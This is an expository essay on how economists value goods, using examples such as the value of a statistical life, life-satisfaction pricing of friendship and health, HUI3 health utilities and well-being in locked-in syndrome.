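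EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The figure is based on 26 estimates, which run from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. Five come from surveys, and 21 come from labor markets, where workers get extra pay for dangerous jobs. (EPA has since decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, as Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*.)

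The agency stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Its regulations typically reduce people's risk of dying by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the price people put on larger risks can be very different.

Suppose two people have no heirs and judge gambles by expected utility. Both assign a utility of 0 to death and 10 to being alive with what they have now. An extra x million dollars adds x to the first person's utility and 1 − e^(−x) to the second's, so even an enormous fortune would add less than 1 for the second person.

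| Extra risk of death | First person would accept | Second person would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,010 | $10,060 |
| 1 in 100 | $101,000 | $106,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $526,000 | $747,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.1 million | No amount is enough |
| 1 in 2 | $10 million | No amount is enough |
| Certain death | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Both people have a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Over the range of risks that the EPA usually deals with, the payments they would require to accept a risk differ by at most $50. Yet one would accept a 10% risk of death for $1.1 million, and the other would refuse any sum. Neither would accept certain death for any sum, since money is of no use to them once they are dead.

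### When extrapolation is reasonable

Extrapolation can still be useful, especially when people have already experienced large falls in a good. In the table of four residents, the residents with a σ of 5 and a σ of 1 need almost the same extra comfort to make up for a 10% loss of friendship. For a 90% loss, they need 12% and 29% more comfort respectively.

Economists who study production have some data of this kind. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) reviews studies of how easily producers replace one input with another, including several that use sudden shocks. In one of these, Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when natural disasters struck suppliers, customers' losses were concentrated where the supplier made a specialized input. Comparable data for human values would come from events that suddenly took away most of a good. How long the loss lasts also matters. A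 factory may find a new supplier within a year, but someone who copes well with a month without friends may not cope with a decade.

Theory can also limit how steeply an indifference curve rises. Suppose we know only that a resident needs 6.6% more comfort after losing half of their friendship, as Ana and Ben do, and that each further loss is at least as hard to make up for as the last. The trade-off at the halfway point implies that a total loss requires at least 15% more comfort, but sets no upper limit. If we also know that one unit of comfort can always replace one unit of friendship, a total loss requires at most 57% more comfort.

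For some goods, technology limits how much people can lose. A coastal city that can desalinate seawater never has to pay more for a liter of fresh water than desalination costs, so that cost sets an upper bound on what its residents would lose if the rivers dried up. For nature as a whole, the equivalent would be the cost of building an artificial biosphere. Costanza and colleagues mention this possibility but note that space missions and Biosphere II, a sealed artificial ecosystem in Arizona, showed how complicated and expensive it would be.

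Physiologists can locate some thresholds directly by studying the body. They know roughly how much water a person needs each day without having to infer it from what people pay for water. There is no comparable theory of how much friendship a person needs, but some people live with almost no friends, and their lives provide evidence about the part of the utility curve that ordinary trade-offs don't reach.

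The most useful new data would therefore come from people who have a tenth of the usual amount of a good or less. Ana and Ben differ noticeably only at those levels, so a thousand more observations of people with half the usual amount would tell researchers almost nothing about which of them is typical. Researchers would need to follow people for years and know how much they had of everything else, because when someone loses friends, health and income together, it is hard to tell how much harm losing friends alone would do. They would also need separate results for each good.

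Knowing how far friendship in the planner's town can fall could be just as useful. If it can't fall below a tenth of its present level, Ana and Ben lose nearly the same amount, and the planner doesn't need to know which of them is typical. If it can fall to zero, the most important thing to find out is whether Ana or Ben is typical.

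## Pricing friendship and health with life-satisfaction surveys

Large surveys include some people who rarely see anyone outside their household and some who are in very poor health. Because these people have much less of a good than usual, they are the group most likely to show whether Ana or Ben is typical. Economists can compare their life satisfaction with other people's and calculate how much extra income would make up the difference. Respondents don't have to say what they would pay for friendship, a question few of them have considered.

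In the simplest version, an economist fits this equation to the answers:

life satisfaction = a + b × income + c × friendship + other influences

Here b is how many more points of satisfaction go with an extra unit of income, and c is how many go with an extra unit of friendship. The price of a unit of friendship is c/b. If seeing friends more often goes with 0.2 more points and an extra £1,000 a year goes with 0.01, the price is £20,000 a year.

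### £85,000 a year for seeing friends on most days

The best-known price for friendship is Powdthavee's estimate, in *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours* (2008), that more social contact is worth up to £85,000 a year. An earlier draft, *Putting a Price Tag on Friendships, Relatives, and Neighbors* (2006), shows how he reached that figure. He used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same people every year. They rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and report how often they meet friends or relatives who don't live with them.

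The draft covers about 54,000 interviews conducted between 1997 and 2003 with people aged 16 to 65. Powdthavee controlled for health, marriage, work and many other factors. He also compared people only with themselves in other years, so that a cheerful or gloomy temperament would not distort the results.

| Change | Effect on satisfaction (points) | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting friends or relatives: rarely to once or twice a month | 0.115 | £57,500 |
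| Rarely to once or twice a week | 0.139 | £69,500 |
| Rarely to most days | 0.170 | £85,000 |
| Talking to neighbors: rarely to most days | 0.074 | £37,000 |
| Single to married | 0.101 | £50,500 |
| Employed to unemployed | −0.286 | −£143,000 |
| Very poor health to excellent health | 0.967 | £483,000 |

The average household income per person was only about £9,800.

The first step up from "rarely" accounts for two thirds of the £85,000, so the first increase in contact seems to matter far more than later ones. But "rarely" means less than once a month or never, which is not the same as having no friendship, and people in that group may live with a spouse and children. They gave only 2% of the answers.

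The figures also don't establish that contact causes satisfaction. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends, and comparing the same person at different times doesn't remove that problem. Powdthavee acknowledges that the results may show an association instead of a cause.

The income figure is an even greater source of uncertainty. An extra £1,000 a year went with 0.002 more points of satisfaction, and the £85,000 price is 0.170 divided by 0.002, in thousands of pounds. Any effect between 0.0015 and 0.0025 would round to 0.002, so rounding alone means the price could be anywhere from £68,000 to £113,000. The income effect is also only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.004, so the price could be as low as £43,000 or have no upper limit.

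When Powdthavee compared each person with themselves over time instead of with other people, the estimated benefit of seeing friends on most days fell by more than half, from 0.383 to 0.170 points. The price of seeing them still rose by a third, because the estimated effect of income fell by an even larger proportion. He agrees that the high prices reflect the weak effect of income, but regards that weak effect as one of his main findings.

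### Multiplying income by 148

An extra £1,000 probably matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists therefore often replace income in the equation with its logarithm, so that each doubling of income adds the same number of points. If losing a good costs c points, the income that makes up for it is

present income × e^(c/b)

Suppose the loss lowers life satisfaction by half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and b is 0.1. To compensate, income must rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Someone with £30,000 a year would need almost £4.5 million. If b were 0.2, a factor of about 12 would be enough.

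Small differences in b therefore produce very large differences in prices, and published estimates of b vary a lot. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) collects several and converts them to the 0-to-10 scale. The table applies some of them to the same half-point loss.

| Evidence on the effect of income | b | Income must be multiplied by | Extra income needed by someone with £30,000 |
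|---|---|---|---|
| British adults followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | 47 | £1.37 million |
| Large lottery wins in Sweden, low estimate | 0.35 | 4.2 | £95,000 |
| Large lottery wins in Sweden, high estimate | 0.50 | 2.7 | £52,000 |
| Small lottery wins in Britain | 1.7 | 1.34 | £10,300 |
| British survey of willingness to pay for satisfaction | 2.0 | 1.28 | £8,500 |

The highest price is about 160 times the lowest, although the loss is the same in every row.

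Economists use lottery wins to estimate how income affects life satisfaction because the winners are random. In ordinary data, satisfied people may earn more because they are satisfied, which would lead economists to overestimate the effect of income. They could also underestimate it, because people may barely notice small changes in household income.

The Swedish lottery study measured the long-run effects of wins of more than $100,000, while the British one measured the short-run effects of small wins. HM Treasury finds the short-run figure closer to what it needs for judging modest policies, because it wants to know what people would give up at the moment of choice. The planner's town would be without friendship for years, so the long-run figure seems more relevant there.

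The lottery studies also suggest that £85,000 is much too high. For someone with average income, Powdthavee's estimate of the effect of income corresponds to a b of about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 10, less than a tenth of even the low Swedish figure. If we keep his estimate of the benefit of seeing friends but use the Swedish values of b, the price falls to roughly £7,000 to £12,000 a year, which is still about as much as the average person in his sample had to live on.

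### The British government's price for a point of satisfaction

The British government uses a single price for all such effects. In 2021 HM Treasury recommended valuing one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year at £13,000 (range £10,000 to £16,000) in 2019 prices. CEP, a research center at the London School of Economics, puts the current value at £15,920 in 2024 prices. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the Treasury would update its well-being guidance, and the Chancellor referred to the 2021 version (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

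At £13,000 a point, the benefit that Powdthavee priced at £85,000 is worth about £3,500.

The bottom of the Treasury's price range is meant to match the value the government already put on a year of life in good health, and the top comes from what people say they would pay for more satisfaction. The Treasury did not rely mainly on the effect of income on satisfaction, which had given prices that seemed unrealistically high, at around £50 for a visit to the cinema. With a b of 0.35, one point of satisfaction for a year would have been worth about £80,000, more than the roughly £70,000 the government assigned to a whole year of life.

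The price is also the same for every point, so a loss of 0.7 points for one person counts as much as a loss of 0.1 for each of seven people. Under the logarithmic formula, the concentrated loss would count for more. The Treasury prefers the constant price partly because it is easy to apply, and suggests that officials could try the logarithmic formula as a check when an effect exceeds half a point. A constant price is reasonable for a new bus route but a poor guide to the loss of all friendship, because it assumes that the last part of a good is worth no more than the rest.

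### What a regression without interaction terms can't detect

Better estimates of b and c would not show whether money can replace friendship. The equation adds a term for income to a term for friendship, so it predicts the same drop in life satisfaction from losing friends whether a person is rich or poor. An economist who fits this equation has assumed that income and friendship don't interact, and can't use the result as evidence that they don't.

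Suppose we survey four groups of equal size and find these average levels of satisfaction:

| | Little comfort | Plenty of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| No friends | 4 | 4 |
| Friends | 6 | 8 |

In these answers, people with friends rate their lives 8 if they have plenty of comfort and 6 if they don't. People without friends answer 4 either way, so comfort does nothing for them. The best-fitting equation without an interaction term gives 3 points for friends and 1 point for plenty of comfort. It implies that three such increases in comfort would make up for having no friends, when in fact no increase would. To detect this, the economist has to add an interaction term, which is 8 − 6 − 4 + 4 = 2.

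As with additive utility in general, the shape of each term also matters. In Powdthavee's equation, moving from "most days" to "rarely" lowers satisfaction by a fixed number of points, while satisfaction rises with income without limit, so some finite income must make up for any loss. If extra income could raise satisfaction by at most 0.3 points, no income could compensate for a half-point loss. Surveys include too few very rich people to show which curve is right at £4.5 million a year, so the claim that this sum would be enough comes from the formula.

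The prices change a great deal without the related assumption that income and other goods have the same effects on people with low and high satisfaction. Mentzakis dropped this assumption in *Allowing for Heterogeneity in Monetary Subjective Well-Being Valuations*, using the same British survey. The table shows the average compensation per month.

| Loss | Usual model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
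| Anxiety or depression | £42,000 | About £8,000 |
| Separation | £31,900 | £6,300 |
| Death of a spouse | £32,300 | £7,100 |
| Little contact with other people | About £10,000 | £2,000 to £4,000 |

The flexible model also has problems. It implies that the most satisfied people would pay to become ill or lonely. Mentzakis attributes this to an odd pattern in the data, in which a higher income makes people slightly less likely to choose the top answer. Although the model lets effects vary with satisfaction, it has no term for the combination of friendship and income.

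### How satisfaction with different areas of life combines

A few studies have tested whether the parts of a good life simply add up. People rate their satisfaction with each area of life and with life as a whole, and the studies compare formulas for predicting the overall rating from the others.

One of the first studies used a survey of 1,535 people in Mexico in 2001. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Rojas (2006)*, the survey covered satisfaction with seven areas: health, economic situation, job, family, friendship, personal life and community. Rojas compared a weighted sum with three alternatives, including the CES formula. The sum predicted overall satisfaction about as well as the others, but Rojas preferred CES for understanding life satisfaction because a sum doesn't let researchers examine how easily one area can replace another.

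The similar fit is weak evidence that satisfaction in different areas adds up, because the formulas give nearly the same predictions for anyone whose life goes fairly well in every area. If someone's satisfaction is 6 in one area and 10 in another, the average is 8 and the square root of the product is 7.7. For scores of 1 and 10, the figures are 5.5 and 3.2, so a survey needs many people with such uneven lives to distinguish the formulas.

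A later study of 4,670 secondary-school students in Catalonia found a different problem. Many students rated their lives 10 out of 10, and some might have gone higher if the scale had allowed it. Such a ceiling can look like diminishing returns. The researchers showed this by running an ordinary regression on made-up data in which satisfaction rose in a straight line but the scale stopped at 10. The regression wrongly produced a curve.

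After a correction for the ceiling, the plain sum fitted the students' answers better than CES did. A model with a separate interaction term for each pair of areas fitted best. Its only clear interaction was that satisfaction with health, living standards and achievements added more to overall satisfaction when students were also satisfied with their knowledge and leisure. The effect was small, at 0.05 on a standardized scale, compared with about 0.3 for each area by itself. Satisfaction with security and relationships, the area closest to friendship, had no clear interaction with the other areas.

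So within the usual range of teenagers' lives, these areas are neither strong complements nor completely independent. We can infer little from this about money and friends, because both studies combine satisfaction scores rather than amounts of money or numbers of friends. A person with one friend may be perfectly satisfied with that friendship. If having a first friend matters far more than having a fifth, the friendship score already reflects most of that difference before any formula combines it with the other scores.

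### Are the steps on the scale equal?

All these calculations treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that the survey answers don't justify this assumption, and that without it researchers usually can't tell which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose everyone in one group answers 5, while half of another group answers 2 and half answers 7. The first group has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.5. But if true happiness is the square of the answer, which keeps the answers in the same order but makes the steps near the top larger, the averages are 25 and 26.5, and the second group is happier on average.

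Bond and Lang's working paper *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018) applies this idea to nine well-known findings and reverses all of them. In the British survey that Powdthavee used, married men seem happier than single men. Stretching the top of the scale reverses this, even when the stretch is mild enough to leave happiness less unevenly spread than income is in the United States. Reversing the same finding for women requires an extreme distortion.

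They also show that a trade-off estimated from satisfaction surveys can change with the assumed distribution of happiness. In European data from 1984 to 2002, one percentage point more unemployment lowered average satisfaction as much as 1.7 points more inflation, assuming happiness follows a bell curve. With the top of the scale moderately stretched, it lowered satisfaction only as much as 1.0 point more inflation. A price for friendship is also a ratio of two effects on satisfaction, so it can change in the same way.

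Stretching the satisfaction scale unevenly can change the estimated prices, because people in the same circumstances give different answers and regressions compare averages. If everyone in the same circumstances were equally satisfied, the prices would not change, because two equally satisfying lives would stay equal. Interaction terms also depend on the scale, so the small interaction among the Catalan students might disappear if the steps on their scale were unequal.

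Bond and Lang also tested the assumption that different groups use the scale in the same way, and rejected it in every case they could test. Getting married, losing friends or becoming disabled may change what a person means by "satisfied".

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that stretching the scale can reverse a finding only if the effect differs between more and less satisfied people, and that most reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for nearly all the usual influences on satisfaction. HM Treasury cites research suggesting that people treat the steps from 0 to 10 as equal. Other economists, including Powdthavee, proposed comparing medians, because stretching the scale can't change which group has the higher median. These replies make it reasonable to believe that friends and health raise satisfaction,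 but they give less support to exact prices, which depend on the relative size of two effects.

### When people choose something other than satisfaction

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction might leave out things people care about. In a 2012 study, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave people pairs of hypothetical options, such as a well-paid job with little sleep and a worse-paid job with more, and asked which would make them happier and which they would choose. The answers usually agreed but differed in systematic ways. People's choices also depended on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status, beyond the effect of these on their own predicted happiness.

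Benjamin and colleagues later studied real decisions by 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The researchers calculated how the students traded off features such as prestige, first from these rankings and then from how happy or satisfied the students expected to be at each hospital. The results differed substantially, although trade-offs based on expected life satisfaction were closer to those in the rankings than trade-offs based on expected day-to-day happiness.

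Life satisfaction is therefore a proxy that also leaves out things people value. This matters especially for friendship, because people care about their friends as well as about enjoying their company. Someone who spends every weekend with a dying friend may be less satisfied with life that year, and a regression would assign those visits a negative value.

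## Asking people to judge or accept the complete loss of a good

Few respondents in a life-satisfaction survey have none of a good, so economists who use such surveys still have to extrapolate to zero. Other researchers have asked about complete loss directly, by having people judge a life in which one good is at its worst level or say how much money they would accept to give up a good.

### Health with one attribute at its worst

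The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) describes a person's health using eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, thinking and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 combinations. Its developers could ask people about only a few of these, so they needed a formula for the rest.

The formula comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976. The theory starts from people's choices between gambles. These choices can depend on attributes that the gamble doesn't affect. For example, someone might accept a risky eye operation while their hearing is good but refuse it if they were deaf. If, for every group of attributes, people's choices between gambles on that group don't depend on the levels of the other attributes, utility must be either additive or multiplicative. It is additive if people find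 the two coin tosses described earlier equally good, and multiplicative otherwise.

When the attributes are less independent than this, a multilinear formula may be the right one, as Torrance, Furlong and colleagues explain in *Multi-Attribute Preference Functions*. It has a separate interaction term for every group of attributes, so the HUI3 would need 247, while the multiplicative formula needs only one interaction constant.

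To find this constant, researchers ask how bad it is to have one attribute at its worst and all the others at their best. Let 0 be no loss and 1 be the loss when every attribute is at its worst, and call the separate losses c₁, c₂ and so on. If they add up to 1, utility is additive and the constant c is 0. If not, c is the solution other than zero of

1 + c = (1 + c × c₁)(1 + c × c₂) … (1 + c × cₙ)

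The table shows what c means when there are only two goods, comfort and friendship.

| Loss without comfort | Loss without friendship | Loss without both | c | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 15 | Losses compound |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Losses add up |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.94 | Losses overlap |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Either loss is total |

Losing two goods is worse than the sum of the separate losses when each can substitute for the other, because the second loss removes the last substitute. If the goods are complements, the combined loss is smaller than the sum. For example, friendship is worth less to someone who has already lost all comfort, so losing it as well does less further harm. Since the answers come from gambles, c also reflects how cautious people are.

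### Losing sight, hearing or both

Feeny, Furlong and colleagues (2002), in *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3*, surveyed a random sample of people aged 16 and over in Hamilton, Ontario. Respondents placed descriptions of health states on a "feeling thermometer". They also compared these states with gambles between the best and worst states, the method described earlier for fixing a utility scale. The resulting scores reflect the preferences of 504 adults, according to *Comparative evaluation of the health utilities index mark 3 and the short form 6D*.

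On a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, the formula, which SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III* (2025) gives, is

utility = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is 1 when its attribute is at its best level. At the worst level, b is 0.61 for vision and for hearing, 0.55 for pain and 0.46 for emotion. The table shows what these values imply.

| At the worst level | Utility | Loss | Separate losses added up |
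|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Hearing | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Vision and hearing | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Pain | 0.38 | 0.62 | – |
| Emotion | 0.26 | 0.74 | – |
| Pain and emotion | −0.02 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| All eight attributes | −0.36 | 1.36 | 4.84 |

Losing one attribute is therefore very bad, but not close to losing everything. A utility of 0.47 means that blindness in otherwise perfect health is as good as a gamble with a 47% chance of perfect health and a 53% chance of death. The losses overlap, so someone who is already blind loses a further 0.33 by going deaf, compared with 0.53 for someone who can see. A planner who forgot two of these attributes would do less than twice the damage of one who forgot only one.

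Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, repeated the study with 1,037 people in five Japanese cities. The eight separate losses add up to 4.50, and c is −0.998, almost the −1 of the bottom row for comfort and friendship, but no single loss is total. With eight attributes, c comes close to −1 whenever each loss alone is fairly large, so the separate losses are a better guide than c to how much is lost when one attribute is left out. Blindness has a utility of 0.42 in Japan, deafness 0.54 and the two together 0.22.

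The lowest possible score is −0.002 in Japan and −0.36 in Canada. Noto and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how people judge states worse than death, but they don't consider the matter settled. In the main Japanese survey, 226 of 774 respondents ranked the worst state no higher than death.

*Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports the same pattern for five attributes of life with urinary problems. The separate losses add up to much more than 1, and the interaction constant is negative.

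Such large sums may mean that the losses really overlap, or that people exaggerate each loss when they imagine it by itself. Most respondents were judging conditions they had never had, and patients' own reports are separate evidence. Both research teams checked their formulas against scores that other respondents gave directly to combinations of problems. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the Canadian formula reached 0.88 for 73 health states and the Japanese formula reached 0.74 for 53. This is good support for the formula in general, but the Japanese test used health states common in the general population, which rarely include two complete losses.

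A single constant also means that if any pair of losses overlaps, every pair must. This is doubtful for sight and hearing, because a deaf person who reads lips or signs depends on sight more than other people do. The figure of 0.14 for someone who is both blind and deaf is calculated from the formula, and the true value could be lower.

### A year without search engines

Researchers can't make people live with their answers to questions about blindness, but they can do so with goods they can actually take away. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, did this for Facebook. They offered a representative sample of American users a sum between $1 and $1,000 to leave the site for a month, and carried out the choice of one respondent in 200. The median user wanted $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, but the difference was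 well within the margin of error.

They then gave a much larger sample of American internet users hypothetical choices about losing a whole category of online goods for a year, such as all search engines or all email. Each person answered one question, about one category and one sum of money, and the survey collected 64,940 answers over two years.

| Category | Median price for a year without it, 2017 | 95% confidence interval |
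|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
| Email | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
| Video | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Online shopping | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $322 | $240 to $432 |
| Music | $168 | $129 to $217 |
| Messaging | $155 | $114 to $210 |

Most of these goods are free, so a planner who looked only at spending would count them as almost worthless. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the prices at the top are high because many people need search and email for their jobs, and because losing a whole category leaves nothing similar to switch to. In the Facebook experiment, users who also had Instagram or YouTube valued Facebook less.

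A service is also harder to replace when everyone around a person uses it. In a laboratory study with students in Europe, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for one month, more than three times what the median American wanted for a year without any messaging service. The samples and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the students said they used WhatsApp to arrange nearly everything with family, friends and classmates.

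Each respondent imagined losing a good that everybody else kept, so the answers may not show how much each person would lose if the planner's whole town went without it. An office worker without email is at a disadvantage only while colleagues have it. If the whole town lost email, people would go back to telephones and letters, and the loss per person might be smaller. The loss per person might be larger for a good that people can't provide in some other way.

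The medians also can't show whether any of these goods is essential to some people. Even if 40% of respondents refused any sum, the median would still be finite. Because nobody was asked about losing search and maps together, we also can't add up the column to find how much people would need to be paid to lose everything on the list.

### Leaving Facebook and feeling better

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 U.S. midterm election. Their subjective well-being went up, although leaving should make people worse off if the median user has to receive about $40 to give up Facebook for a month. They also spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and they knew less about the news.

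People wanted to be paid to give up Facebook, yet their well-being improved without it. One explanation is that people misjudge what life without Facebook would be like. Those who had gone four weeks without it valued it less afterward and kept using it less, which supports this explanation. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much consumers gain from Facebook. It could also be true that people want things besides feeling good, such as knowing the news, just as the medical students described earlier did not rank hospitals by expected happiness alone.

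If people overestimate the loss of something they use every day, the same may apply to search engines and the HUI3, and the true losses would be smaller than these studies suggest. We shouldn't assume the same about friendship, because people who left Facebook had other ways to see their friends and used them. They spent part of the time they got back on a close substitute, as when the planner moves resources from a forgotten good to the others.

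### Refusing any price

Lim and Baron report that many people refuse to name a price when researchers ask what they would accept for the loss of a public good. Psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called the values behind such refusals protected values. Their *Protected Values* (1997) describes them as absolute values that people resist trading off, particularly against economic ones. Philip Tetlock and colleagues call a value "sacred" when a community gives it "infinite or transcendental significance", as Gibson quotes them in *Making Sense of the Sacred*. Tetlock has also studied when people find a trade-off taboo. According to *What's bad is easy*, this typically happens when someone asks them to put a dollar value on something like freedom.

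A refusal seems to fit Hanemann's result that there is no limit to the compensation people may need for a good without substitutes. But protected values don't behave like a preference for an essential good. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, summarize earlier findings:

- People who hold a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.
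- They say that they shouldn't buy stock in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference to any forest.
- They are less willing than other people to destroy one forest in order to save several.

No utility function that rises with the amount of forest fits these answers. Even under the minimum rule, losing a large forest is worse than losing a small one. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are mainly rules about what people may do, and only secondarily judgments about how good the results are. Someone can refuse to sell a forest at any price and still think the world would be only slightly worse without it.

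Baron and Leshner also tested how firm the refusals are. In their first experiment, 50 students judged 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with lead pipes. In 57% of cases, they said that no benefit could make the action acceptable. When the interviewer asked them to try to think of such a benefit, they found one in about half of these cases, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute answers.

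A later experiment with 63 people included a control. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for actions that participants had to find exceptions to, and hardly changed for the others. Participants had to reconsider 51 absolute answers, and came up with an exception to about two thirds of them. Twenty of the exceptions exchanged a thing for more of the same kind, such as one species for several others, and only nine exchanged it for a different good. Someone who would sacrifice two species to save 20 has given up an absolute rule, but hasn't said that anything else can replace species.

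In 66% of conflicts between two protected values, such as a choice between cutting famine relief and cutting protection for endangered species, people didn't think it immoral to sacrifice either one. Fewer people stood by a protected value when the harm was small or unlikely. Since most real decisions involve small or unlikely harms, this suggests that economists can measure some trade-offs that people at first call impossible.

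The refusals aren't just careless answers, however. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin found that people with strong protected values made the same choices whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, while people with few protected values were easily swayed by the wording. Tanner and Medin's participants also tended to feel obliged to act, whereas Baron's mostly felt forbidden to.

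To learn about the shape of utility, researchers would have to ask people to compare states of the world instead of asking them to sell something. For example, they could describe two towns, one poorer and one without forests, and ask which is the better place to live.

### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The HUI3 developers could have ended up with an additive formula if the separate losses in their survey had added up to 1. UNDP did not base its 2010 switch from an average to a cube root for the Human Development Index on a survey of this kind.

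Both versions imply a price for longer life, the extra income per person that makes up for a life expectancy one year shorter. The index scores life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years, and income on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000 a year. If we keep these limits fixed and let Y be income and L life expectancy, the price of a year is about

- Y × ln(750)/65 with the average, or a tenth of income;
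- Y × ln(Y/100)/(L − 20) with the cube root of the product.

| Income per person | Life expectancy | Price of a year, average | Price of a year, cube root |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50 | $20 | $5 |
| $1,000 | 60 | $102 | $58 |
| $50,000 | 82 | $5,092 | $5,012 |

The change hardly affects the rich country, but it cuts the price in the poorest one by more than three quarters. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2012) objects to the much lower weight on long life in poor countries and to the very high value of extra schooling, which is many times what schooling adds to earnings. He thinks most users of the index won't notice either problem. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* adds that UNDP's reports had never explicitly discussed the trade-offs in the index.

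The low price follows from treating the components as complements. In a poor country, income is even closer to its floor than life expectancy is, so multiplying the components gives more weight to income. But the same formula makes long life essential, so no amount of income could make up for its complete loss, just as no amount of money could make up for losing all water, even though a little water has a low price.

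Critics complained that UNDP's new formula for the Human Development Index made Africa look worse. In a reply that PelicanWeb reposted, UNDP argued that they should judge the method by its principles and not by whether they like its conclusions. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) answers that the formula does lower the scores of the least developed countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and suggests starting instead from the trade-offs that the index ought to have. According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, the alternative index that Ravallion proposed has more sensible trade-offs, but UNDP's index ranks countries more sensibly.

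This argument is about which formula is best, and none of the parties measured what people would give up for a longer life. When UNDP changed its formula in 2010, people in Benin didn't start to regard income and long life as complements. A town planner could adopt the new formula as a precaution, because it penalizes neglect of any component, but couldn't use it to learn how badly the townspeople would miss their friends.

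## Lives in which a good is missing

Some people have almost none of a good that nearly everyone around them has. They may be paralyzed, or live for years without a partner or a job. Their lives are evidence about the part of the utility curve where Ana and Ben, the two residents with the same trade-offs today, disagree. If a good is strictly complementary to all the others, a life without it should be worth almost nothing, however much of everything else it contains.

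### Losing movement and speech

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. The person is conscious but can't speak or move their arms and legs, and in the classic form can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Most people imagine this as a terrible life. The Canadian formula based on the public's ratings of health gives a score of about −0.07, slightly worse than death, to someone who can't walk, speak or use their hands but is otherwise in perfect health.

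For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and asked them to rate their own present well-being. The scale ran from −5, for the worst period of their lives, to +5, for the best period before the syndrome. Sixty-five patients gave complete answers with the aid of a helper, typically eight years after their stroke.

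Of these, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or higher, which Bruno and colleagues count as happy. This group's median was +3, which is 80% of the way from the worst period of their lives to the best. The other 18 had a median of −4. An average across both groups would describe few of the patients well.

The missing answers could change the proportions a lot. Seventy-seven people never replied, and Bruno and colleagues suspect that they may have been the worst off. Another 26 replied but left out important questions, and they had more pain and less education than the 65 who answered them. The share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere between 28%, if all 103 of the missing people were unhappy, and 89%, if all of them were happy. Even 28% is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can have a good life without movement and speech, but we can't tell from this survey how a typical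 patient feels.

Some respondents may also have hidden their distress, because they depended on a caregiver to pass on their answers. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* reports that 49% of 51 patients were in pain and that most of those in pain had not told clinical staff.

Patients who had lived with the syndrome longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. Deaths alone probably can't explain the happy majority, because more than 80% of patients survive for ten years once their condition is stable. Suppose 20 out of 100 patients die, all of them unhappy, and nobody else's happiness changes. If 72% of the 80 survivors are happy, then about 58 of the original 100 were happy from the start.

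*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports how patients' quality of life changed over six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, quality of life was stable or improved for nearly three quarters of the study's 39 patients, and how disabled patients were at the start didn't predict their quality of life at the end.

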